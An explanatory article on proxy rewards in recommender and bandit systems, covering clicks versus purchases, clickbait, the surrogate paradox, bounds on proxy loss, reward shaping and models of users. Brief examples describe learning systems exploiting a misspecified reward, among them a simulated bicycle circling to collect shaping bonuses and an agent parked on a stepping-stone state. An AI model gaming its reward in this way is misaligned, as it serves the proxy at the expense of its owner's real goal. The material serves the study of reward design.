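# Surrogate rewards in deployed learning systems: clicks, clickbait and the true objective

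## Why learning systems are trained on clicks and other substitute rewards

A proxy reward (or surrogate reward) is a signal that a machine-learning system maximises in place of the outcome its owner wants. The most common is the click. Recommender systems, which pick the articles, films or products a person sees, learn largely from clicks, as do many advertising systems. Chat assistants learn in part from a similar signal, users' approval of their answers. The primary reward, or goal, is the outcome the owner wants, such as a purchase, a renewed subscription or a reader who is glad to have read the piece. Most of the difficulties with proxy rewards arise because clicks arrive within seconds and by the million, while evidence of the goal is usually slower and scarcer.

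### A news page with two headlines

A news site with one article and two candidate headlines needs a policy, which is a rule for choosing which headline to show a given reader in a given situation. One policy is to always show the first headline. Another is to show the first to phone users and the second to everyone else. The simplest way to choose between the headlines is an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns readers to versions of the page and compares the results.

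Upworthy, an American publisher of viral stories, ran 32,487 of these tests between January 2013 and April 2015, and its records are now public. Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, put the average version at 3,569 showings and 54 clicks, a click-through rate of 1.52%. A headline can move that number a long way. For one article on fracking, "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" drew 15 clicks from 2,675 showings, while a version built around Yoko Ono drew 34 from 2,734, more than twice the rate. Visitors saw the headline and sometimes a picture, but not the article, so nothing in the article itself could influence the click. (The archive has a flaw. Between June 2013 and January 2014 a caching fault served one version at a time instead of randomising visitor by visitor, and the archive's maintainers, whose estimate appears in *TEA-Time* (2026), think it affected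 about 22% of the tests.)

An even split has a cost. Until the test ends, half the readers get the worse headline, and a news story goes stale within a day or two. Many publishers therefore use a bandit algorithm, which shifts readers towards the better headline while the test is still running. In one commercial tool the loop runs as follows, according to Parse.ly's *How Headline Testing works*:

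1. Show. A visitor arrives and the page displays one of the headlines.
2. Observe. The tool counts one impression, and one success if the visitor clicks.
3. Update. For each headline the tool keeps two counts, α (clicks) and β (impressions without a click). Together they define a beta distribution, a curve that gives the plausibility of every possible click rate. Its average is α/(α+β).
4. Show again. For the next visitor the tool draws one click rate at random from each headline's curve and favours the headline with the higher draw, a rule that goes by the name of Thompson sampling.

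Early on, the curves are wide and either headline can win the draw. As the counts grow, the curves narrow, and the headline with the higher click rate wins nearly every time. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing*, compared a bandit of this kind with Yahoo's practice of splitting traffic evenly and then rolling out the winner. The bandit got 3.69% more clicks in tests using recorded clicks and simulated users.

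A contextual bandit adds information about the reader. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) applied one to Yahoo's front page in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*. In each round the learner sees the reader and the available articles (the "arms"), picks one article, receives a reward for it and updates its rule for choosing. It does not learn how the reader would have responded to the other articles, so it must sometimes show articles that currently look worse, in case they are actually better. Li and colleagues set the reward at 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, which makes an article's expected reward equal to its click-through rate. On Yahoo's records, their method got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that treated all readers alike.

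The usual yardstick for such a learner is its regret over T rounds,

$$R(T)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t^*}\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t}\Big],$$

that is, the reward the best arm in each round would have earned, minus the reward the learner did earn. The formula is the same whatever $r$ measures. If $r$ is a click, a learner can bring its regret per round almost to zero while the site loses subscribers.

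Newsrooms now commonly use bandits. In Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024), the newspaper's recommendations team reported that algorithms help fill nearly half of its home page and that a contextual bandit often ranks the stories. Editors can still pin a story to the top or guarantee it a minimum number of showings.

A site with thousands of items usually trains a model on past clicks to predict how each user will respond to each item, then shows the user the items with the highest scores. *Clicks can be Cheating* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) divides the features such a model can use into exposure features, which the user sees before clicking (the title, the cover picture), and content features, which the user encounters afterwards. Because exposure features prompt the click, a model that fits the clicks well will rely on them and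 neglect the content, even when it has good measures of the content's quality.

Sites also test new policies on logged data, the records of past actions and their outcomes. If the old system picked articles at random, an analyst can keep only the visits where the random pick matches the new policy's pick, and average the rewards from those. The log used in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), again from Yahoo's front page, recorded only visits and clicks on the story. An analyst can use such a log to compare policies only on clicks.

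### Rare, late or never observed

Ideally, a learning system would be rewarded directly for achieving its goal. *Extending Open Bandit Pipeline to Simulate Industry Challenges* (van den Akker, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which draws on work at the travel site Booking.com, explains that this is often infeasible because success is too rare, comes too late or is too hard to trace to any one action.

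Purchases are rare, which makes them a noisy signal to learn from. Upworthy's average headline collected 54 clicks. If one in fifty of those clickers had gone on to buy something, the same test would have yielded about one purchase per headline, too few to rank the headlines. The relative error of a count is roughly one over its square root, which is about 14% for 54 clicks and 100% for one purchase. Advertisers have the same problem, because purchase rates in their campaigns can be far below click rates.

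One reason learning systems are trained on substitute rewards is that the true objective, such as a subscription renewal, is often observed too late. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, treat recommendation as a contextual bandit with some immediate feedback, such as plays and skips, and some delayed feedback, such as finishing a series or renewing the subscription. Netflix ultimately wants members to stay, but its engineers found it impractical to optimise retention alone. Waiting for slow signals also leaves the policy weeks out of date, which makes it particularly bad at recommending new titles. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Impatient Bandits*, face the same trade-off between a full reward that may take several weeks and short-term proxies that reflect the goal imperfectly. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026),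 in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, describe a similar delay at Thumbtack, a marketplace for local services. Customers there convert weeks after the company sends them a message, which is too late to train the system that chooses the messages, so teams train on a faster signal. A system that chooses headlines could not wait for renewals either, because a headline would be out of date long before most of its readers came up for renewal.

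User satisfaction may never be recorded. Wang and colleagues point out that many users are reluctant to leave feedback after a click, and some Netflix members finish a show without giving it a thumbs up or down. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats measuring satisfaction as a separate research problem that comes before any training on it. Even when an outcome is recorded, its cause may be unclear. Van den Akker and colleagues give the example of a banner that offers either a free taxi or a 15% discount with a hotel booking. The site can record whether a visitor booked, but it is much harder to establish whether she did so because of the banner or something else on the page. A click on the banner is easier to attribute but is a weaker measure of commercial success.

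*A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (Takehi, Asami and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice between training on the goal and training on a proxy as a tradeoff between variance and bias. Training on the goal gives high-variance estimates because the outcome is missing from many records. Training on the proxy lowers the variance but introduces bias, because the proxy does not quite match the goal. More data of the same kind reduces the variance but not the bias.

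In some advertising, the system's purpose is to get clicks, so rewarding clicks doesn't conflict with the true objective. Pan and colleagues accept the click rate as a reasonable reward in these cases.

### Clickbait in numbers

Clickbait has no settled definition. *Clickbait detection* (2026) uses the word for content that entices people to click but offers little of substance, a practice that is profitable because clicks bring advertising revenue. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (2025), which covers Spanish-language news, also counts teasers that withhold a fact which the article then supplies as promised. The narrower sense matters for proxy rewards, where clickbait means content that attracts clicks with its headline or picture and then disappoints the reader.

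Suppose the news site wants people to read its article to the end, and 100 readers see each headline.

| | Teaser headline | Plain headline |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who see it | 100 | 100 |
| Readers who click | 10 | 5 |
| Readers who reach the end | 1 | 2 |
| Share of clickers who reach the end | 10% | 40% |

A policy that learns from clicks picks the teaser, which gets twice as many clicks as the plain headline but does half as well on the true objective. In the Thompson sampling loop, the teaser has α = 10 and β = 90 and the plain headline has α = 5 and β = 95, so the policy will show the teaser to roughly nine of the next ten readers. Neither count records whether a reader gives up after the first paragraph.

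The share of viewers who finish is the click rate times the share of clickers who finish, which is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 for the teaser and 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 for the plain headline. Because the teaser's click rate is twice as high, a larger share of its viewers would finish if its clickers finished more than half as often as the plain headline's, but they finish only a quarter as often.

Checking whether the readers who click are also the ones who finish would not reveal this problem. Of the 15 people who clicked on either headline, 3 finished the article, while none of the 185 who did not click finished it. Clicking predicts finishing very well among individual readers, even though the headline that increases clicks reduces finishing. Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox.

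Some newsroom tools measure a little more than clicks. Chartbeat's headline testing tool counts a "quality click" when the visitor spends at least 15 seconds of engaged time on the page after clicking. In its sample test, 39,084 visitors saw the winning headline, 1.12% of them clicked, and 83% of those who clicked stayed for the 15 seconds. This measure excludes readers who leave at once, but most articles take much longer than 15 seconds to read.

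### Three faults with different cures

When a policy does well on its proxy but poorly on the goal, the proxy may favour the wrong option. In the choice between the teaser and the plain headline, showing the teaser to more readers always reduces the number of finished articles. Lee and colleagues deliberately built such a case in synthetic data. Their proxy rose with the goal across users (a rank correlation of 0.77) but ranked the options in exactly the reverse order, and the policy that maximised it did 50% worse on the goal than choosing at random. More data doesn't help in such cases, because it only makes the learner more certain to choose the wrong option.

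A proxy can also be roughly right at first but fail when optimised too far. A third headline might be so dull that only 3 readers in 100 click and 1 finishes. Replacing it with the plain headline raises clicks from 3 to 5 and finished articles from 1 to 2. Switching from the plain headline to the teaser raises clicks to 10 but lowers finished articles back to 1. Netflix's engineers seem to have this problem in mind when they call the click rate a strong baseline but warn that over-optimising it can promote "clickbaity" items. Repeated training pushes the optimisation further. Wang and colleagues describe a spiral in which a model recommends clickbait, users click on it, and those clicks become training data for the next model. Automated writing also adds to the optimisation. Sudhir (2026), in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, describes fine-tuning on A/B test results as the standard way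 to make a language model write engaging headlines, so clicks now influence which headlines are written as well as which one is chosen.

A learner can also have too little data from a proxy that ranks the options correctly. Suppose the publisher ultimately wants renewals, and finished articles are a proxy that ranks the headlines correctly. If the true finishing rate is 1% for the teaser and 2% for the plain headline, and each is shown to 100 readers, the teaser will tie or beat the plain headline about 39% of the time by chance. More readers would fix this, as would a more frequent signal that ranks the headlines the same way.

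A misaligned proxy and a noisy estimate are easy to confuse. Netflix's engineers often see a model improve on recorded data and then get flat or negative results in a live test. They usually blame a proxy that is out of line with long-term satisfaction, but a noisy estimate could produce much the same pattern. Lee and colleagues therefore check alignment (whether maximising the proxy advances the goal) separately from learnability (whether the learner can find the best policy for that proxy, and how fast). They put alignment first because a misaligned reward can do harm for weeks before anyone notices.

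Anyone who runs such a system needs to know when a proxy misleads, so that a policy gains on the proxy and loses on the goal, and when combining signals helps. Van den Akker and colleagues listed both as open problems at Booking.com in 2022. YouTube replaced one proxy with another when it moved from views to watch time. A combined reward keeps several at once, usually as a weighted sum; a simple one at Netflix might use whether a member played a show, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up. Signals can also work together without being added up. In *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, Lee and Kosorok (2026) study a learner that sees a proxy after each action without using any of its limited measurement budget, then decides whether to use part of that budget to measure the goal. They judge the learner on the goal alone, and the learner uses the proxy mainly to pick out the cases where the goal is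 worth measuring.

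## Theory: when maximising a proxy lowers the goal, and when adding it helps

A shop that wants purchases but trains on clicks can send its customers one of three messages. Suppose it sends each message to 10,000 randomly chosen customers, then waits long enough to count both clicks and purchases.

| | Message A | Message B | Message C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| Purchases per 100 customers | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
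| Share of clickers who buy | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of non-clickers who buy | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.21% |

Maximising clicks lowers purchases here, even though customers who click are much more likely to buy, whichever message they receive. Across all 30,000 customers, 9.6% of clickers buy something, compared with 0.2% of everyone else, so clicks look like an excellent proxy when checked against purchases customer by customer. But a policy that maximises clicks sends everyone message A and gets 0.8 purchases per 100 customers, compared with 1.0 for choosing messages at random and 1.2 for always sending message C.

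Like the teaser headline, this is an example of the surrogate paradox. Clicks show which customers are likely to buy, but a policy has to choose between messages, and clicks rank the messages in exactly the wrong order.

Chen, Geng and Jia named the paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007) and showed that it can arise even with proxies that pass several of the formal tests statisticians had proposed. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (2023) recounts the standard medical case, a drug against irregular heartbeats. Patients with irregular heartbeats die of heart disease more often, and the drug reduced irregular heartbeats, so regulators approved it. Later trials found that it significantly increased cardiac deaths.

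Lee and colleagues produced the paradox on public data with a routine modelling choice. The data describe patches of forest, the arms are seven types of tree cover, and the goal is to choose the right type. The proxy is a classifier's confidence in its answer. Engineers often give rare classes extra weight when training a classifier, and the more weight Lee and colleagues added, the worse the proxy became. The policy that followed the classifier's confidence went from 50% more accurate than always giving the best single answer to 83% less accurate. When it was 27% less accurate, the correlation between proxy and goal across individual cases was still +0.32. Lee and colleagues recommend comparing the averages of proxy and goal across arms instead, a check that also exposed a backwards reward in Thumbtack's notifications. At that same point, the correlation across arms was lower but still positive,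 at +0.21, so even this better check can detect the problem late.

### The surrogacy condition

Medical statisticians met this problem early because counting deaths in a drug trial can take years. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict rule for when a faster measure may stand in for the true outcome. Once the faster measure is known, the treatment must tell us nothing more about the outcome. For the shop, this means

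$$P(\text{buy}\mid\text{click},\text{message})=P(\text{buy}\mid\text{click}),$$

and the same for customers who don't click. Put causally, the action affects the goal only through the proxy. Prentice also required the proxy to predict the outcome in the first place.

The rule works for clicks if the shares of clickers and non-clickers who buy, $p_1$ and $p_0$, are the same for every message and $p_1$ is larger. A message with click rate $c$ then produces purchases at the rate $p_0+(p_1-p_0)c$, which rises with $c$, so the message with the most clicks also has the most purchases. With the shop's overall rates of 9.6% and 0.2%, the formula predicts 1.34, 0.97 and 0.69 purchases per 100 customers for messages A, B and C. The actual order is the reverse because the share of clickers who buy differs between messages, at 5% for one and 20% for another.

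This is often more complicated when the proxy is not a yes-or-no measure. Suppose viewers are satisfied if and only if they watch at least 20 minutes. One film holds everyone for 20 minutes, while another holds half its viewers for an hour and the other half leave immediately. Satisfaction depends only on minutes watched, so the condition holds. But the second film has a higher average (30 minutes against 20) and satisfies half as many people. Prentice had to rule out treatments whose effects on the proxy cancel out in the outcome, and a similar problem arises for a learner that maximises average minutes.

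Whether the condition holds depends on which actions are being compared. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when doctors compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, clicks might be a sound proxy for choosing what time to send message C but a bad one for choosing between C and A. A proxy that has worked well may therefore fail once the options change.

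Redefining a click to make it a better proxy can run into a problem that Prentice described in breast cancer screening. He considered using diagnoses of advanced cancer in place of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women outside it run almost no risk of dying, and narrow enough that women inside it run the same risk whether or not they had been screened. Meeting one condition makes the other harder to meet. A "quality click" that requires a minimum reading time has the same problem, because a short minimum includes disappointed readers and a long one excludes people who go on to buy. The surrogate index, which predicts a long-term outcome from several short-term ones, relies on a version of Prentice's conditions.

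In 2013 VanderWeele discussed conditions that rule the paradox out and proposed three questions to ask of any candidate proxy, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists. For the shop they would run roughly like this:

- Does the message affect purchases by some path other than the click? Message A might irritate people who never open it, so that they turn off notifications and miss the next sale.
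- Do clickers buy more because of something else about them? Keen shoppers click a lot and buy a lot. They could hide the fact that the page behind message A puts buyers off, in which case each extra click does harm.
- Does the message bring clicks from one group while clicks lead to purchases in another? A teaser might attract curious people who never buy, and lose shoppers who would have clicked if they had seen a price.

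Prentice's criterion is weakest on the second question. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the criterion ignores common causes of the proxy and the outcome. Because of such causes, comparing people who click with people who don't may not show the effect of making people click.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into *DCEO*, a system for product search on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. It judges a proxy by how much a user's long-term purchases would rise if the ranking pushed the proxy up by a given percentage. A proxy can predict purchases very well and still do badly on that measure. But DCEO estimates the rise with a model fitted to past behaviour, so it removes the influence of keen shoppers only as far as the model's data on each user can identify them.

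### How much a wrong proxy can cost

The surrogacy condition is too strict for most real proxies, which makes it useful to know how much an imperfect one can lose. Suppose the shop converts clicks into expected purchases, so that the proxy value $P(a)$ and the goal value $G(a)$ of each action are in the same units, and suppose they differ by at most $e$ for every action. Write $\hat a$ for the action with the highest proxy value and $a^*$ for the truly best one. Then

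$$G(a^*)\le P(a^*)+e\le P(\hat a)+e\le G(\hat a)+2e.$$

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because $\hat a$ has the highest proxy value. So the true value of $\hat a$ is at most $2e$ below that of the best action. The gap reaches $2e$ only when the proxy underestimates the value of the best action by $e$ and overestimates the value of $\hat a$ by $e$.

With the predictions of 1.34, 0.97 and 0.69 purchases, the shop's proxy is 0.54 too high for message A and 0.51 too low for C, so the bound allows a loss of almost 1.1 purchases per 100 customers. The actual loss is 0.4. Giving every message the same score of 1.0 would lower the bound to 0.4, because that score is never off by more than 0.2. A proxy that doesn't rank the messages can therefore have a stronger guarantee than one that predicts individual purchases well.

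The bound uses the worst error over every available action, whereas a correlation averages over many cases. Adding actions can raise the worst error but cannot lower it. For example, a click model that is accurate for headlines editors write may be very inaccurate for headlines written by a language model trained on clicks.

So far we have treated click rates as exact, but in practice the site estimates them, and picking the highest estimate tends to overstate the winner's click rate. Suppose a site tests 20 equally good headlines, each with Upworthy's average of 3,569 showings and a true click rate of 1.52%. Chance alone spreads the measured rates with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured click rate will average about 1.9%, which is 25% above its true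 rate. With two headlines the overstatement would be about 8%, and with 100 it would be about 34%.

When the headlines do differ, some of the winner's lead is real. If the true values and the errors follow bell curves of equal width, half of the lead is error however many headlines compete. Both halves grow with the number of headlines, so choosing from a longer list still raises the winner's true value. But true values often have a ceiling, and once the leading headlines are close to it, a longer list adds mostly error. Showing each headline more often would reduce the error that comes from chance, but it would not help with headlines whose click rates overstate their worth, which a policy that picks the highest click rate tends to choose.

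Lee and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation where the messages differed a little in overall quality but none suited one kind of user better than another, so personalising them could gain nothing. They fitted a model of the reward, let a policy choose the message with the highest predicted reward for each user, and scored that policy with the same predictions. With 20 messages, the apparent gain from personalising reached 32%. When they corrected the predictions with recorded outcomes, the gain was zero or somewhat negative.

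One defence is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each policy's estimated reward and pick the policy with the highest result, as Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) do in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*. A policy with little data behind it then needs a higher estimated reward to be chosen. They also found that the usual formulas make the penalty too small when samples are small, so they enlarged it. This method protects only against noise, so a cautious estimate of clicks still favours clickbait if clickbait really does get more clicks.

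### Goals with missing parts

The loss in the three-message example has a limit because there are only three messages. A system that can keep adjusting what it shows may do more damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a system whose proxy contains some of the things its owner cares about and omits others. Their result rests on these assumptions:

- The owner's satisfaction depends on several attributes of the world and rises with each of them.
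- The attributes compete for limited resources, so that at the limit more of one means less of another.
- The proxy rises with every attribute it includes, but it leaves at least one out.
- The system keeps raising the proxy towards the highest value it can reach, and nobody changes the proxy along the way.
- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the owner. (Formally, the possible states above any given level of satisfaction form a closed and bounded set.)

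Under these assumptions, the system will eventually push the owner's satisfaction below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the system can lower it and use what that frees to increase the attributes in the proxy. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The fifth assumption is necessary as well as sufficient, so without it the result fails for some incomplete proxies.

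Their own illustration is a recommender. The owner wants ad revenue, engagement quality, diverse content and community well-being, and adds the four together. The squares of the four can sum to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. A path under that limit might look like this, if no attribute can fall below zero:

| | Start | Later | Later still | Proxy at its maximum |
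|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7.07 |
| Engagement quality | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7.07 |
| Diversity | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Well-being | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Proxy** | 2 | 10 | 14 | 14.1 |
| **True total** | 16 | 20 | 16 | 14.1 |

At first, maximising the proxy raises the true total from 16 to 20. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the total falls. The last step is the worst trade-off, adding 0.14 to the proxy but taking 1.86 off the total. An owner who watched only the early results would have good evidence that the proxy was sound. The loss stops at 14.1 here because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The theorem's arbitrarily large losses require an attribute that can fall much further.

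How far this applies to a real site depends mostly on the second and fourth assumptions, since some neglected qualities may improve along with the proxy, and companies do change their metrics. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system wastes nothing and the owner keeps resetting the proxy to the attributes that matter most at the margin, each small step improves the true total. If the owner instead forbids any change in the omitted attributes, every gain on a suitably built proxy is a real gain. That is hard to do, because the owner probably left those attributes out for lack of a way to measure them.

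### When adding a proxy helps

None of this means that a shop should throw its clicks away. Suppose it wants to know how many more purchases message C brings than message B. It has an estimate from actual purchases that is right on average but noisy, with variance $v$. It also has an estimate from clicks that has no noise but is wrong by a fixed amount $b$, the bias. If it gives the clicks a weight $w$ and the purchases the rest, the expected squared error is

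$$(1-w)^2v+w^2b^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight and the error that remains:

$$w=\frac{v}{v+b^2},\qquad \text{error}=\frac{vb^2}{v+b^2}.$$

When $v=4$ and $b=1$, purchases alone have an error of 4 and clicks alone an error of 1. The best mixture puts a weight of 0.8 on clicks and has an error of 0.8, which is lower than either. If the shop has ten times the data, the variance falls to 0.4 while the bias stays at 1, so the best weight on clicks drops to 0.29 and the error to 0.29. Purchases alone would have an error of 0.4, so the clicks still help, but much less than before.

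A weight that was right at the start can become harmful. If the shop left it at 0.8 after collecting the extra data, the error would be about 0.66, and it would do better to ignore clicks. The mixture beats purchases alone only while $w$ is below $2v/(v+b^2)$. This limit shrinks as data accumulate, so a weight set once from early results will eventually exceed it.

In practice, nobody knows $b$, and estimating it takes purchase data, which were scarce to begin with. If clicks overstate the value of every message by the same amount, the comparison between messages is unaffected and $b$ is zero for this purpose. Takehi and colleagues' HyPeR method makes a trade of this kind when it learns from logged data.

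When a frequent signal ranks the actions correctly, its benefit is faster learning. Lee and colleagues simulated two rewards that favoured the same message, one observed every time and the other a tenth of the time. A learner given the whole dataset at once did equally well with either reward. When it learned step by step, it was 50 percentage points ahead early on with the frequent reward, but the gap later closed.

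### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

The shop might instead keep purchases as the reward and add a small bonus for each click, to give the learner some guidance between purchases. Reinforcement learning, in which a system takes many actions in a row and each one changes the situation, has an exact account of which bonuses are safe. Ng, Harada and Russell gave it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Assign every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. When the system moves from $s$ to $s'$, pay it a bonus of

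$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to each later step (1 if there is none). Whatever numbers the designer chooses for $\Phi$, the policies that were best without the bonus remain best with it, and no others join them. (With no discount, every run must come to an end, and the end must have a potential of zero.)

This is because the bonuses cancel. With no discount, the system gains a situation's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving. Over a whole visit, only the starting potential is left, and no policy can change where the visit starts. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, sets out the proof in terms of long-run value. The bonus lowers the value of every action in situation $s$ by the same $\Phi(s)$, so their order doesn't change. This holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

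Suppose a news site gives its home page a potential of 0 and an open article a potential of 1. A click then adds 1 to the reward, and going back to the home page subtracts 1. A reader who opens ten articles and abandons each one for the home page adds nothing to the total. A flat bonus of 1 per click would add 10 for the same visit, because going back would subtract nothing.

In the 1990s, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles near its starting point. In Klassen's simplified numerical version, each step carries a penalty of 1 and each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, so a step forward and a step back give a net reward of 1, which the agent can collect repeatedly. If the step back also carries an extra penalty of 3, as the potential rule requires, the round trip loses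 2, the same as it would without the bonus.

Even a modest proxy reward for an intermediate step can greatly reduce the true reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states: an ordinary state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward $M$. After each visit to the goal, the system returns to the ordinary state. If $M$ is 20 and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is 1 in 100 per step, the best policy averages about 0.19 per step. If the proxy changes the stepping stone's reward to 1, a twentieth of the goal's, staying there forever gives a proxy reward of 1 per step, compared with about 0.21 for the policy that is best for the true reward. A system that maximises the proxy therefore stays at the stepping stone, where its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can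 get.

Marklund and colleagues prove this only for their three-situation model, but they expect the same failure wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it that is undesirable in itself is easy to repeat. Clicks and purchases can fit that description, since a customer who has just bought a sofa won't need another for years but can click on pictures of sofas every evening.

The potential rule is also close to the only safe one. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any other bonus, apart from simply rescaling the reward, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the problem. A safe bonus changes how the learner reaches the best policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one without them that starts from different initial value estimates.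 A good potential is therefore a good estimate of the long-run value of each situation. On the shop's figures, a click on message A should count for 0.05 purchases and a click on message C for 0.20.

The theorem is of little use for a bandit that makes one choice per visitor. The visit ends after a single action, so the rule allows only a bonus that is the same for every message. A bonus for clicks is larger for message A than for message C, and with enough weight it will reverse the choice.

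### What a weighted sum can reach

Many platforms rank by a weighted sum of several signals. Sometimes the owner values each signal, for instance because clicks bring advertising money and purchases bring commission. These weights reflect what the owner wants, so they should stay fixed as data accumulate. But if clicks are included only because purchases are a noisy signal, their weight should shrink as more purchases are recorded. A single weight is often set for both reasons, which makes it hard to tell when to change it.

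Suppose the shop values both signals and scores each message by its clicks per 100 customers plus $w$ times its purchases per 100.

| | Score | Wins when |
|---|---|---|
| Message A | 12 + 0.8*w* | *w* is below 17.5 |
| Message B | 8 + 1.0*w* | never |
| Message C | 5 + 1.2*w* | *w* is above 17.5 |

Adding purchases to the reward changes the choice only if one purchase counts for more than 17.5 clicks. A shop that tried a weight of 10 would get the same choice as with clicks alone, and might wrongly conclude that purchases don't affect it.

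No other message beats message B on both counts, which makes it Pareto-optimal, but no weighted sum selects it. As Jeunen and colleagues note, a weighted sum can reach all Pareto-optimal options when they form a convex front, which means roughly that the compromises bulge outwards between the extremes. Message B sits slightly inside the straight line from A to C, so A or C always scores higher.

This matters less if the shop can randomise. Sending A to half its customers and C to the other half gives 8.5 clicks and 1.0 purchases per 100, which is better than B on clicks and equal on purchases. Marklund and colleagues include a proof that, for systems that act repeatedly, mixing policies always makes the set of attainable averages convex. Maximising a weighted sum still doesn't single out the half-and-half mixture. At $w=17.5$, A, C and every mixture of the two have the same score, and after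 the slightest change in the weight, maximising the sum means sending everyone the same message. Randomising also doesn't help if the shop wants each customer to get a compromise.

A different formula can pick B directly. Zhang and colleagues describe how Taobao's search engine adds up weighted logarithms of its predicted scores, which is equivalent to raising each score to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. If purchases have twice the weight of clicks, the products are 7.7 for message A, 8.0 for B and 7.2 for C.

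None of these formulas determines the weights. Jeunen and colleagues treat the weights as the action and look for those that maximise a single overall outcome, such as long-term retention. The platform must then vary its weights at random and still measure the long-term outcome. Choosing weights this way also can't make up for a missing signal. If message A leads customers to turn off notifications, and the shop records only clicks and purchases in the week after sending, no choice of $w$ will account for the sales the shop loses later.

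## Models of users and publishers who respond to click-based ranking

In the last section's example, the click and purchase rates of the shop's three messages stayed the same whatever policy the shop used. On a real site, users and publishers respond to the policy. People who regret the time they spend on a site may stop visiting, and publishers who earn money from clicks write headlines that get clicks. Economists and computer scientists model these responses as games, in which each player makes the best choice for themselves given what the others do. The models are simple enough to solve exactly, but each result depends on one or two assumptions that may fail in practice.

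### Users who watch more than they want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after noticing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. The platform in their model wants its users to be happy but can only observe how long they stay.

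Each user has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to visit, and its judgement counts as what the user really wants. The impulsive self takes the next item whenever the last one appealed to it, before the reflective self has a say. Three numbers describe the content:

- Value $v$ is the average worth of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- Span $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
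- Moreishness $p$ is the chance that an item makes the impulsive self take another.

Every item also takes up time worth $W$ elsewhere. The reflective self wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average. After that the user gains nothing but stays until an item fails to hook the impulsive self, which adds another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. This gives

$$\text{items}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \text{benefit}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

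If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away. Suppose $W=1$ and $q=0.8$, and $v$ either stays at 2 or rises with moreishness as $2+0.8p$.

| Moreishness | Items per visit | Benefit, value fixed | Benefit, value rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that made its content steadily more moreish would get longer and longer visits, until users suddenly quit. If the content's value to users stayed fixed, every increase in moreishness would hurt them. If its value rose too, the early increases would help them, so time spent would be a good guide to their benefit only at first. In both cases, a platform that maximises time spent ends up with the longest visits users will accept, which leave them with no benefit.

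The sudden exit depends on users knowing what a visit will be worth to them. Users who underestimated the influence of their impulsive self would keep returning even when visits left them worse off, and the platform would get no warning.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that maximises time is worse for users than the best available content, it either is more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. For example, a long series of instructional videos has a longer span and a lower value than one short video that would have answered the question. Time spent is a good proxy for users' benefit if nothing is very moreish and everything has about the same value. If $p$ never exceeds 0.1, all values lie within 0.1 of 2, and users stay for five items of the best content, then maximising time reduces their benefit by at most 1.2 units out of roughly 5.

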